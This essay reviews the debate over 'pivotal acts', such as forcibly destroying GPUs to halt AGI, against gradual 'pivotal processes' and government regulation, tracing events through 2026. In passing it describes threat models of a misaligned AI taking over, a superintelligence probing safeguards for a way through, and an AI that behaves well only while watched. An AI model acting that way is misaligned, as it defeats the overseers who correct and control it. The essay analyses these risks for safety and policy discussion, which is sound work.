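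Another participant drew a distinction that would have helped in 2022, between telling people that they are doing something terrible and telling them that they are the kind of person who does terrible things. People who accept the second description may feel free to do worse, and others may give up trying to talk to them. By that standard, "villain" was a poor choice of word in both Wentworth's advice and Critch's warning.

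## What each side meant by "pivotal act"

The term "pivotal act" caused more confusion than "villain" did. Yudkowsky had defined it by what an act achieves, while Critch defined it by who carries the act out. Most of Critch's first essay attacked one way of carrying out such an act. Many other people had never read a definition and based their understanding of the term on the GPU example.

### Yudkowsky's definition

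When Arbital's entry on pivotal acts appeared in 2015, it called any event "pivotal" if it would make a large difference a billion years later. This included catastrophes, such as a misaligned AI taking over the world. Someone who asked for the easiest pivotal act could therefore be told that it was destroying the world, which is probably much easier than saving it. On 16 November 2021, a LessWrong commenter who found this confusing got Yudkowsky's agreement and edited the page. Since then, the entry has used "pivotal act" only for good events, "existential catastrophe" for bad ones, and "astronomically significant event" for both.

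The revised entry contains two tests that aren't quite the same. The first is whether the act makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The second is whether it upsets the gameboard, either by settling a win or by drastically raising the chance of one. To explain the second test, the entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, good ones red and bad ones black. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the game would go on. A card that raised the chance of drawing a red ace from 50% to 51% would be well worth having but wouldn't be pivotal.

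That one percentage point might well qualify under the first test alone, since a slightly better chance at the whole future is worth a great deal. The second test rules it out, but the entry gives no threshold, so it is unclear whether an act that improved humanity's chances from 50% to 65% would qualify.

Force, secrecy and private companies aren't part of either test. The entry's list of potential pivotal acts includes making some people far smarter than anyone alive today, which might not require AI. Its borderline cases include a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, don't count because neither would solve the alignment problem.

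Yudkowsky expected a pivotal act to involve force because he thought that stopping every other AGI project takes a great deal of power, and that any act which did so would shock people. Someone who accepts his definition but not those beliefs can hope for a pivotal act that hardly anybody minds. The LessWrong post *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023) gives an absurd example: eating ten bananas in sixty seconds would be a pivotal act if it prevented anyone from ever deploying a misaligned AGI.

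The post's more serious example is the creation of a global institution that could regulate AI effectively. Its author still thought that preventing misaligned AGI requires a lot of control over the world, but didn't think one body had to hold all of it. For example, if somebody wrote an article so clear and so widely read that everyone able to build an AGI understood alignment too well to build a bad one by accident, the control would be spread across the readers' brains, and the writer would have needed only an internet connection.

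### The guard and its critics

Arbital labels "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that its author asks readers not to stretch its meaning. Yudkowsky expected people to be tempted to stretch it, because someone who learns that a favourite project matters less than they had hoped can usually find some chain of events that makes it "relevant".

His example is an AI safety grant applicant who wants to write about robotic vehicles putting truck drivers out of work, because the applicant knows how to finish that paper. The applicant argues that unemployment could slow economic growth, that slower growth could make countries more hostile, and that hostility would make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each step might be true, but truckers' jobs are one small influence among many. Uploading researchers passes the test because nobody else would be producing uploads, so that act could make most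 of the difference by itself.

The entry warns only against using the term too broadly, which was Yudkowsky's worry. But many people in 2022 used it too narrowly, assuming that a pivotal act had to be a company's attack on its rivals.

Several readers of Arnold's *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* thought trying to protect a term's meaning was the wrong approach. One said "pivotal act" sounds like something a literature professor or a journalist might make up, so people were bound to use it loosely. This reader suggested basing future names on the definition and making them duller, such as "gigayear benefit". Another wanted acronyms, since nobody thinks they understand an acronym before looking it up. Arnold replied that acronyms soon become hard to tell apart. A third reader considered the effort doomed because the meaning of jargon always depends on context, and recommended using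 more words.

The angriest objection came from someone who opened the Arbital page on Arnold's advice and gave up partway through. The site says it is rude to misuse a guarded term, and the reader replied that a writer can't make something rude by declaring it so. The page also introduces several synonyms and two abandoned terms, and it refers to the habits of "AI alignment researchers". The reader suspected these were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. Arnold thought this was an overreaction to an unfinished textbook. He found it strange to refuse to learn what Yudkowsky meant by a term that people were discussing only because Yudkowsky used it.

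He was right about that, but a guard works only on people who read it, and this one put off a reader who was trying to. That reader planned to keep using "pivotal act" the way other people did. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wanted to drop the term altogether. Arnold answered that anyone who disliked the idea should avoid the term and not water it down.

### Critch's definition and common use

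Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* defines a pivotal act as one that is sufficient by itself and comes from a "single agent-like entity", which could be a person, an institution or an AI system. This definition doesn't mention force. His *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* criticizes a forcible act, but it describes that act as a pivotal act "of the form" of forcibly shutting down all other projects, which allows for pivotal acts of other forms.

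Not all of Critch's arguments against the narrow kind of pivotal act apply to the wide definition. A company's rivals have good reason to fear for their safety if it plans to destroy their hardware. They have less to fear if it plans to upload fifty researchers and let them think, although they might worry about what the researchers would do next.

The entry *What are "pivotal acts"?* on the reference site AISafety.info says the term typically means using powerful AI to take unilateral action that greatly reduces the risk from AI, usually by delaying progress or limiting who can build dangerous systems. Its example is destroying computing hardware. The entry adds that a human attack on a single AI lab might also count in typical use, which doesn't fit well with the requirement of powerful AI.

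It also reports that Yudkowsky meant the term only for acts that use powerful AI. Arbital's list is looser, but the emphasis makes sense because MIRI's researchers wanted a task so limited that an AI could do it before anyone had solved alignment completely. To show how much power and precision this would take, they often used the example of making two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level and then stopping. An AI that could reliably do this without side effects could plausibly carry out a pivotal act.

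The table applies the three usages to test cases. "Decisive" means the act ends the danger or drastically improves the odds, and "forcible" means, as it does for Critch, that the act violates private property or threatens to.

| Case | Decisive? | One actor? | Forcible? | Uses advanced AI? | Who would call it a pivotal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying all GPUs once, with no follow-up | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Common use |
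| Uploading fifty researchers and running them very fast | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Arbital, common use, perhaps Critch |
| A treaty against AGI that states enforce | If it holds | No | Against violators | No | Arbital, as a borderline case |
| A delay of a few years, with no plan for using it | No | Either | Either | Either | Common use, if one actor causes it |
| The AI immune system, built by one body | Assumed | Yes | Yes | In the detector | Arbital, Critch, common use |
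| The AI immune system, built by many | Assumed | No | Yes | In the detector | Arbital |

Only Critch's own example is a pivotal act in every usage. The uploads may not meet his definition, because it requires the act to be sufficient and the researchers might fail to solve alignment. Destroying the GPUs once doesn't meet it because that isn't sufficient, although a company that planned to do it would be exactly the kind he was criticising.

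A commenter on *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* pointed out that a system that kept destroying new GPUs would also need an off switch, because people would lose most of the value of the future if they couldn't stop it once they knew how to build aligned AI.

The last row depends on whether many actors can perform one act. Another commenter on the same post disliked the term because it suggests that a single action has to remove the risk, when a series of actions by people and AIs might do so over months or years. The author replied that anyone can give a sequence of actions a single name and treat it as one action. This is a fair answer to the complaint about the number of steps. It doesn't address Critch's complaint about the number of actors, because giving one name to the actions of twelve governments doesn't make those governments one actor.

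Defining an act by its results also makes it hard to know in advance which acts qualify. One commenter's example of a pivotal event was an AI takeover that narrowly failed, killed a great many people and frightened every major government into a permanent ban. The commenter added that nobody should try this. The author thought there was less than a 10% chance that the ban would follow, because governments might decide that other people had been careless and build their own AGI. The two agreed that a lasting ban would be pivotal but disagreed about how governments would behave.

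The same difficulty affects Critch's warning about intentions. A company that intends a pivotal act may be wrong about whether the act would be pivotal. Its rivals would have the same reasons to race and to be afraid even if the plan could never have worked.

### When a delay counts

In reply to Arnold's complaint about mere delays, Bensinger said that a delay can be part of a pivotal act if somebody pairs it with a way to use the extra time to reach a good long-term outcome. For example, if a second plan will succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after the first AGI, a six-year delay is enough.

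The other possibility is a delay that can last as long as necessary. Bensinger said that the acts he had seen Yudkowsky propose were of this kind. He preferred them because a plan with a fixed delay assumes that people can do something very new within a set number of years, and such assumptions are often wrong.

Arnold answered that the people he had in mind were not pairing the delay with anything. When he had pointed this out to them in person, they had seemed to realize for the first time that they needed to. Another commenter did have a plan for the delay, which was to hold off AGI for ten years and use the time to solve alignment. This commenter expected alignment to be much easier once people knew what AGI looked like, but still too hard to solve within OpenAI's lead at the time, which was about six months.

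Two people could agree on Arbital's definition and on the length of a delay, but disagree about whether the delay was pivotal because one of them was more hopeful about alignment research. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance of solving alignment in any given year. They have about a 5% chance in six months and about a 65% chance in ten years, so a ten-year delay would greatly improve the odds. If their chance is only 1% a year, the same delay raises it from about 0.5% to just under 10%. That is a large proportional improvement, but humanity would still probably lose.

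### A milder example changes the conversation

In October 2022 a critic of pivotal acts wrote on the EA Forum that it was a bad plan to build an AI that would ensure nobody ever built a misaligned AGI. The post cited both of Critch's essays. The critic saw safety as an ongoing process with several layers, including monitoring and careful deployment.

Bensinger agreed with much of this. He said a successful pivotal act using AGI would need all of those layers and would have to begin an ongoing process, since an act that only delayed doom would be a failure. But he thought the process would have to start with a fast, discrete action. He asked what Critch would do instead, given that consumers might eventually be able to train a world-destroying AGI on a personal computer.

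He also compared the situation to a fire. A fire department isn't a government, and sometimes it should put out the flames before asking everyone's opinion. Bensinger said that the actor could be a private body, a government or some combination of the two, although the comparison makes it sound as if a private group would act first and governments would arrive later.

The critic then read Bensinger's example of fast brain emulations watching over AGI projects and found it "much more reasonable" than burning all GPUs. They explained that they had objected to the term because it suggested one dramatic action, perhaps involving coercion, that would guarantee safety forever. They could see some of their own proposals overlapping with Bensinger's definition, and said they would be much more open to a dramatic act if a single lab seemed likely to invent a world-destroying AGI fairly soon.

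This was one polite conversation, but it suggests that the GPU example had done some harm by making the idea sound more coercive than Bensinger's version. The critic still wondered how the emulations would find every dangerous project and what they would do to stop one. The gentler example also didn't change the critic's expectations of more time before AGI, a wider spread of AI power and better government policy than Bensinger expected.

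### Unilateral governments and later drift

People still disagreed about the term in a later LessWrong thread. One participant wrote that there is "nothing inherently unilateral about pivotal acts" and that an ordinary moratorium would count as one if it actually helped. Another continued to call any pivotal act that relied on superhuman enforcement tools unilateral, even if a US government agency carried it out, because it would surprise nearly everyone else with influence over the world. They expected such an act to destroy trust and raise the risk of extinction, even if it delayed AGI.

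That is a reasonable use of "unilateral". An American agency that disabled Chinese data centres without warning would be acting unilaterally, even if many officials in Washington had approved. This example also fits Critch's concern with a single agent better than the common picture of a rogue company does.

Someone else argued that if the whole world agreed on a pivotal act, it would just be regulation. So one person would call a successful worldwide ban a pivotal act and another would call it an alternative to pivotal acts, even if both expected it to have the same effects.

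Even people who knew the Arbital page could misremember it. John Wentworth told a LessWrong author that something which doesn't buy ample time is not a pivotal act, and linked to the page. Martin Randall pointed out that the page only requires an act to drastically improve the odds, and Wentworth marked his agreement. The author had also collected comments in which Wentworth, Scott Alexander and Yudkowsky seemed to use "pivotal act" to mean shutting down all competing AI projects. The comments show that all three regarded a complete shutdown as a pivotal act, but not that they thought it was the only possible one.

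### Which disagreements remain

With the terms fixed, several apparent disagreements between Critch and his opponents disappear:

- They agree that humanity needs a change large enough to put it on a safe path. By Arbital's definition, Critch's immune system would be a pivotal act even if many institutions built it.
- Neither side needs to claim that a pivotal act is violent, secret or the work of a private company.
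- Neither side thinks that destroying the GPUs once and walking away would save anyone.
- Most of the argument over delay goes away if people state how long the delay will last and what somebody will do with the time.

The remaining disagreements are about the world. Bensinger understood Critch's distinction and still thought that a pivotal process was very unlikely to be what saves the future. New definitions would not settle these questions:

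- Does planning a forcible shutdown do more harm, through racing and fear, than the plan is worth?
- Can anyone align an AI powerful enough to carry out a decisive act before they have solved alignment in general?
- Can many modest changes add up to safety, or does at least one step have to be decisive?
- Will governments act together before somebody builds an AGI that kills everyone?

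## Whether governments can be persuaded in time

Critch's alternative to a forcible shutdown depended on governments acting before somebody built a fatal AGI. He hoped AI companies could bring this about by showing surprising early capabilities to "neutral-but-influential outsiders", who would then help with regulation.

For this to work, those capabilities have to arrive well before AGI, and the outsiders have to draw the right conclusion from them. The rules they help write must also stop dangerous projects everywhere, not only in the country that saw the demonstration. Critch wrote that there were "many viable options" for regulating AI without leaving all the work to one company, but he didn't describe them, and one reader asked for three.

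### "Humanity should do X" is not a plan

The EA Forum commenter who made this complaint was thinking of people who worry about extinction while most organisations around them don't. Telling such people that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help them if they can't make the UN care. People who expect the UN to be persuadable generally oppose unilateral acts already, so the commenter thought whether it can be persuaded was the biggest crux, the question on which a change of mind would be most likely to change people's conclusions.

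The complaint is slightly unfair to Critch, who did suggest a first step, but several readers doubted that it would lead anywhere. One thought the evidence for taking AI seriously had been available for decades and didn't expect a future turning point, guessing that impressive AI would mostly make people want more of it. Another asked who the neutral outsiders were supposed to be, since many of the clever people who knew about AI had already seen the danger, and politicians would be too busy with political maneuvering to look at the evidence.

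A demonstration that convinces governments may have to be dangerous. Self-driving cars and AI that predicts protein shapes had not made governments act, so one participant thought a company would have to show something that at least threatened to transform the world. This would also show competitors what was possible, which could start the arms race the company wanted to prevent.

Some early evidence in Critch's favour came from another EA Forum commenter, who had been telling software engineers about PaLM, a Google language model, and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Many of them now instinctively saw the technology as dangerous and started thinking about safety, though they had no plan. The commenter thought a shock may change political actors' priorities without making them any smarter, and that people who have prepared can take advantage of the change. For example, somebody who already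 knew everyone at the FDA when COVID-19 arrived, and had factories and trial designs ready, would have found it much easier to get a vaccine approved quickly. If that is right, a demonstration is most useful to people who have already drafted legislation.

### Gain-of-function research as a practice run

Wentworth's counterexample was gain-of-function research, in which scientists sometimes make viruses more dangerous to learn which mutations could start a pandemic. Critch was counting on ideas for regulation and frightening demonstrations, but Wentworth pointed out that the world had plenty of both for this research and still had not banned it.

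Wentworth thought AI would be harder for governments to handle than gain-of-function research. People know what a plague looks like and why it is frightening, whereas the central problems in AI are difficult to notice. There is also no giant economic incentive to make viruses more dangerous. He therefore didn't consider gain-of-function research a great analogy, but the differences strengthened his case, because governments had failed at what looked like the easier task.

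Yudkowsky called Critch's Idea A impossible and challenged him to "Go get gain-of-function banned" first, since that should be vastly simpler. One person replied that they might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet if they were watching from outside the universe, but didn't think it was productive to give up on mainstream institutions. That attitude is reasonable, though it concedes that the odds may be poor.

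Nate Soares, posting as So8res, reported that people had already tried something similar. In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists to do everything they could to make governments sane about biological risk, because he saw the aftermath of COVID-19 as a practice run for AI. The pandemic had cost trillions of dollars and, by his figure, killed tens of millions of people. He saw the opposition as about half a dozen researchers who thought their work was cool and might be helpful. By October 2022 he judged that the effort had achieved "approximately nothing".

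How much this tells us about governments depends on how hard people had tried to persuade them. A commenter under Critch's essay recalled that leading biosecurity experts hadn't concentrated on a gain-of-function ban because they saw easier ways to reduce the danger. Under Soares's post, another commenter noted that nobody in the discussion had listed any campaigns or policy papers to show that there had been a valiant effort. Readers did describe one clear failure, in which Congress dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's spending plans. One of them blamed a lack of grassroots support. A British reader, however, got the impression from the pandemic that influencing policy was easy and too few people were doing it.

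The commenter who remembered the biosecurity experts still saw reasons to attempt a ban as practice. Campaigners would learn what works, or at least what obstacles to expect, and their mistakes would do less harm than mistakes over AI. A clumsy attempt to regulate AI could turn the industry against all regulation. It could also make one political party known as the anti-AI party, and the other might then oppose restrictions on principle.

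### Where the comparison may fail

Several people thought governments would treat AI differently from COVID-19 because AI threatens governments themselves. One commenter thought the pandemic had been terrible for individuals but had left most states relatively stronger. Another replied that it had strained the politics and economies of both the United States and China, and that a deadlier disease would strain them more. The first commenter expected states to react to a convincing demonstration that AI could overthrow a government, but thought that whether they reacted helpfully was still open to influence.

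By then the United States had begun restricting China's access to the chips used to train AI. One reader thought this should end the debate about whether the US government would treat AI like gain-of-function research, since it had done nothing comparable about viruses. The restrictions show that a government will make large sacrifices over AI. But their aim was to stay ahead of China, and a government with that aim isn't obviously closer to agreeing with its rival to stop.

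The responsible officials differ too. When Yudkowsky's challenge came up in another LessWrong discussion, one participant said that gain-of-function research belonged to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a decades-old agency that funds such work and doesn't like listening to outsiders. AI had no equivalent agency, the participant said, and when officials asked what to do, as they kept doing, the experts shrugged or disagreed with each other. The participant thought politicians might well act if most experts agreed.

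A sceptic in the same discussion wanted the ban spelled out in as much detail as a law. If officials had to approve every program before anyone ran it, the sceptic argued, the whole technology industry would fight them, and they would need staff who could recognize AGI by reading code. If officials only looked for lawbreakers, they would mostly catch people who worked in public. The sceptic's example was George Hotz, a programmer whose home-made self-driving system was noticed by the US road safety regulator because he posted videos of it.

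The optimist thought that if an AGI project cost more than $1 billion, there might be fewer than 20 firms to watch across the Western world, and that these firms would report each other for cheating. The two largely agreed that a limit on computing power would be easier to enforce than a rule about what counts as AGI. Such a limit works only while AGI needs a lot of computing power.

Gain-of-function research is also only one case. Steve Byrnes asked for a theory that explained why governments were still funding it and also predicted that they would respond well to AGI. He accepted that the outcome might depend largely on who happened to be in power, but said that people should then collect more cases. Others offered some, including fixing the Y2K computer bug, tracking asteroids, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons.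 Daniel K., a LessWrong commenter, thought governments were strange enough to fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, and suggested keeping perhaps a 10% hope.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that governments will limit dangerous AI in time. They also think the chance of seeing no gain-of-function ban is 50% if governments are going to succeed with AI and 90% if they are going to fail. Learning that there is no ban should lower their estimate to (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 19%. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are similar, Wentworth's example is a good reason to be more pessimistic without being enough to justify certainty.

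A defender of Soares replied that none of the successes was as hard as AGI would be, so governments would have to do better than they ever had. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about nuclear weapons, which the great powers could control partly because uranium and centrifuges are hard to get. He would have been more optimistic about AI if it had the same limits. Instead, he compared AI to a bomb that produces more and more gold until, at some unpredictable point, it ignites the atmosphere.

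### What became of gain-of-function research

The United States has restricted this research more than once. In 2014, the government halted federal funding for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous, Zimmer and Anthes (2025) reported in the New York Times. The first Trump administration replaced the halt in 2017 with a procedure for reviewing risky proposals. One LessWrong commenter complained that even during the halt, federal money still reached Ralph Baric, a prominent coronavirus researcher.

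Trump returned to restricting gain-of-function research in his second term. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes a 2024 policy that would have brought two kinds of risky research under one review process from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, Trump signed an order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and in countries with too little oversight. It also let US agencies stop funding other biological research that they considered a threat.

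The *Trump Executive Order Tracker* (2025), compiled by the law firm Akin, lists the terms that agencies must put in their grants. An institution that breaks the rules may immediately lose its funding and be ineligible for federal life science grants for up to five years.

Two days after the order, the NIH announced that it would not consider new grants for dangerous gain-of-function research, and in June it said it would suspend existing ones, according to Reason (2025). Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and one of the field's harshest critics, called the order a "major step". Other critics were disappointed that it didn't immediately ban all federal funding for the research. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, complained that the order defined the paused research poorly and could cover a broad range of experiments.

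The science office then missed its deadline at the start of September 2025. In August 2026, fifteen months after the order, researchers were working under a temporary pause and a broad definition, and Stanford's *Dual Use Research of Concern*, the university's guidance for its own scientists, still described Stanford as awaiting further regulation.

This measure covers one country and works by withholding money, so it has little effect on a laboratory that takes no federal grants. It falls short of the ban Yudkowsky asked for, but Soares's "approximately nothing" is no longer accurate. The same president relaxed the rules in one term and tightened them in the next, which fits Byrnes's suggestion that a lot depends on who is in power. The reversal doesn't fit Critch's account very well, because no new demonstration had just persuaded neutral experts.

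The order is also weaker evidence about AI than it might seem. NIH funds so much of this work that it could stop a large part of it by publishing a notice. The leading AI companies get their money from investment and sales, so a government that wants to stop them will need leverage other than funding.

### Whether persuading them would be enough

In his July 2022 survey of other people's plans, Soares had an imaginary Critch propose that the AGI teams agree not to race or cut corners on safety. Soares replied that the chance for this had passed around late 2015, when OpenAI was getting started. He thought an alliance would still relieve much of the time pressure, but that its members would have to use their cooperation to end the acute risk period before someone outside the alliance destroyed the world. That would require leaders who could tell a good plan from a bad one.

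The imaginary Critch then asked for global coordination, or for regulation by some major country. Soares said it couldn't be done, although he endorsed attempts to prove him wrong and recommended practising on pandemic policy. He also thought it would solve too little, because bureaucrats couldn't distinguish real solutions to alignment from false ones and building an unaligned AGI would get cheaper every year. He called good enough global coordination a "win condition", but thought the world wasn't close to being on track for it.

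Soares's point about bureaucrats is a stronger objection to licensing alignment methods than to enforcing a halt, because licensing requires officials to understand alignment. To enforce a halt, they mainly have to find large collections of chips and make sure nobody is using them to train a more powerful system. MIRI itself later began advocating an international halt.

By October 2022 Soares had heard two arguments for keeping some hope in governments. The first was that AI may need only fairly small interventions, a view he said he didn't really understand. The second was that governments may listen to senior advisers, and the people worried about AI would be more senior in twenty years. He had some sympathy for the second argument, but wanted to know why the voices of reason would have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

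A reader who worked on improving institutions thought twenty years was longer than necessary, because activists outside effective altruism normally allow six to ten years for a significant reform and expect several failures on the way. The reader cited an eight-year, $100 million campaign by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures that helped win a law letting Medicare negotiate drug prices. A commenter elsewhere pointed out that smoking bans took about fifty years after scientists learned that cigarettes cause cancer. Six to ten years from Critch's first essay would be 2028 to 2032. That may be soon enough, depending on when AGI arrives, but fifty years would almost certainly be too long.

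### What governments have done about AI

Wentworth later returned to his comment and wrote that he should probably lose at least "some Bayes points", meaning that the past year's events had counted against his prediction. He didn't think he should necessarily lose many, because there was still no ban on research into more capable AI and none looked likely. But the world had moved marginally closer to governments stopping such work.

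Attention to AI's dangers came before action. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The labs didn't pause. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November Britain held the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and more than two dozen other countries signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm, though the declaration didn't oblige any of them to limit AI.

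Critch was right that impressive AI would get influential people's attention before AGI arrived. But the demonstrations were mostly products such as ChatGPT, which the public saw at about the same time as politicians did.

Rules took longer, and some didn't last. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's governor vetoed an ambitious safety bill in 2024 but signed a narrower one, SB 53, the following year. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual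 revenue. They must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million.

These laws mostly help outsiders see what developers are doing. A company that publishes a weak safety plan and follows it has met most of their requirements. The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and it lets the European Commission have a model withdrawn from the European market.

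### Two models withdrawn for nineteen days

In June 2026 the US government took a much stronger step by issuing an order on AI. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, the White House had been changing its mind for a week about whether to issue one, until doing nothing was apparently no longer an option. The order set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The government said in the order that it did not intend to require licences.

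On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice, whatever the order says. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was still withholding information about the framework in November.

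Many people in 2022 would have been surprised that the US government could take a leading company's best models off the market so quickly, using powers it already had. This counts against the view that governments can't act on AI at all. But withdrawing a model from customers doesn't stop the company from training the next one, and Yudkowsky expected the danger to come from that training. The government also acted alone, and other countries can't easily join a system whose rules they haven't seen.

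### The developers ask and the president refuses

By summer 2026 some of the loudest calls for restraint came from inside AI companies. On 28 July more than 1,100 of their employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In 2022 a reader of Soares's post on warning shots had mentioned a prediction market that gave a 7% chance of some prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The letter isn't enough to resolve that market, because it isn't clear that any one event changed researchers' minds, but many of them were plainly taking the risk seriously.

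Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out the legislation he wanted. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators inside their labs. The government could block a risky training run. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

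Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the September call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). So the opportunity that Soares thought was lost in 2015 had at least begun to return, though four rivals who endorse a slowdown haven't yet agreed to one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

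Trump's position shifted during the autumn. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By early November he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He seems to have opposed standing rules that would bind the government as well as the companies, but evidently not all government control, since his administration had forced two models off the market five months earlier.

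The table separates four things that people tend to run together when they say that governments are, or aren't, acting on AI.

| Kind of action | Position in December 2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Letters, summits and public concern from the heads of leading companies | Obliges nobody to stop |
| Disclosure rules | In force in California, and due in New York in January 2027 | A developer can report a danger and carry on |
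| Power to stop one developer | Used by the US against two Anthropic models; available to the EU within its own market | Controls access to a model more than its training |
| Binding international limit | None | |

Critch was closer to right on the first two rows than his opponents' tone in 2022 suggested. His opponents were right about the last row, which was the one Wentworth had asked about. The third row doesn't fit either side's view well. A government acted forcefully, but it did so secretly and alone, not through the broad, consensual regulation Critch hoped for.

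Both sides also expected different obstacles from the ones that arose. Wentworth and Soares stressed the money to be made by ignoring safety, and Critch was counting on neutral outsiders to push for rules. In late 2026 the companies were still building as fast as they could, but their leaders were asking for legislation and the president was refusing it. Critch's method of persuasion had worked on many insiders but not yet on the president, who had the most power to act.

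### What would count as evidence now

More letters, summits or disclosure laws would do very little to settle the dispute, because both sides can now explain them. Critch's case would be much stronger if Congress gave the government power to block training runs and officials then blocked one over the developer's objections. It would be stronger still if the United States and China agreed on a limit and let inspectors verify compliance. Finished rules on gain-of-function research that also covered privately funded laboratories would help his case less, but they would partly answer Yudkowsky's challenge.

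The clearest evidence for the pessimists' view would be a serious accident that everyone blamed on AI, followed by a year or two without any binding limit. Their view would also gain support if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, or if the government blocked a dangerous training run and then gave way when the company warned that China would get ahead.

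## Whether many partial measures can add up to safety

The disclosure laws and export controls of 2026 are partial measures, and nobody thinks any one of them ends the danger from AGI. Critch's hope for a pivotal process depends on such measures accumulating until humanity is safe. Bensinger expected them to fall short unless at least one step was decisive. Jan Kulveit, the researcher who wanted to drop the term "pivotal act", debated this question with Bensinger in 2022 at greater length than Critch discussed it in either essay.

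### How people make a nuclear plant safe

Kulveit thought the term "pivotal act" artificially divided the things people can do about AI into pivotal acts and everything else. Someone who thinks in these terms will probably ignore a measure that cuts the risk by a tenth and try to devise heroic acts instead.

Kulveit called this a wrong-way reduction, David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. Here the messy problem is how to reduce the risk from AI, and the tidy one is how to stop every other project, for which people can brainstorm answers such as tiny robots that destroy GPUs. Kulveit thought the tidy problem was harder, and he challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

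Kulveit's main analogy was a nuclear power plant. Engineers make a plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, so that a failure in one part doesn't spread to the rest, rather than by relying on a single strong measure. Kulveit accepted that heroics sometimes work. Firefighters might save a plant by bringing emergency cooling, and armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down. He claimed only that most safety, including in AI, comes from other kinds of measures.

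Several safeguards together can be much more effective than any one of them alone. Suppose a plant has five independent safeguards, and each stops 80% of the accidents that get past the others. Together they let through only about one accident in 3,000. But if there is a 10% chance that one cause will disable all five, the overall chance of failure is just over 10%, and a sixth safeguard with the same weakness barely helps.

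A misaligned AI much cleverer than its guards could be a cause of that kind, because it could study all the safeguards and look for a way through each one. Reactors don't do this, so the analogy is much better for AI that people can still outwit than for a superintelligence.

### Forces instead of acts

Kulveit wanted people to ask which forces push AI development in a safer direction and who could strengthen them. The force might be profit, culture or the usefulness of a technique, and might come from one engineer, a social movement or a piece of mathematics. For example, developers may come to want alignment because aligned systems perform better. He didn't think this would be enough to make AI safe, but he thought such forces could become strong enough without any event that people recognized as important at the time.

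Commercial pressure is real, since customers don't want an assistant that ignores instructions. It is much weaker against an AI that behaves well only while people are watching, because customers would be just as happy with that AI until it began to misbehave.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI with human feedback, made a related objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his June 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*. He thought the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act was misguided. He argued that aligned AI systems could shorten the dangerous period by speeding up alignment research and demonstrating the risk convincingly. They could also use up what he called "free energy", the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. If aligned AI has already fixed the software flaws and taken the profitable work, a rogue AI has less to exploit.

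Christiano thought the search for a single pivotal act led to unrealistic ideas about what AI labs should do. His alternative, in which no single measure has to be decisive, needs well-behaved systems that are roughly as capable as the dangerous ones. Such systems are likely to exist if AI improves gradually and several developers keep pace with each other, but much less likely if one system leaps far ahead.

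### Bensinger's replies

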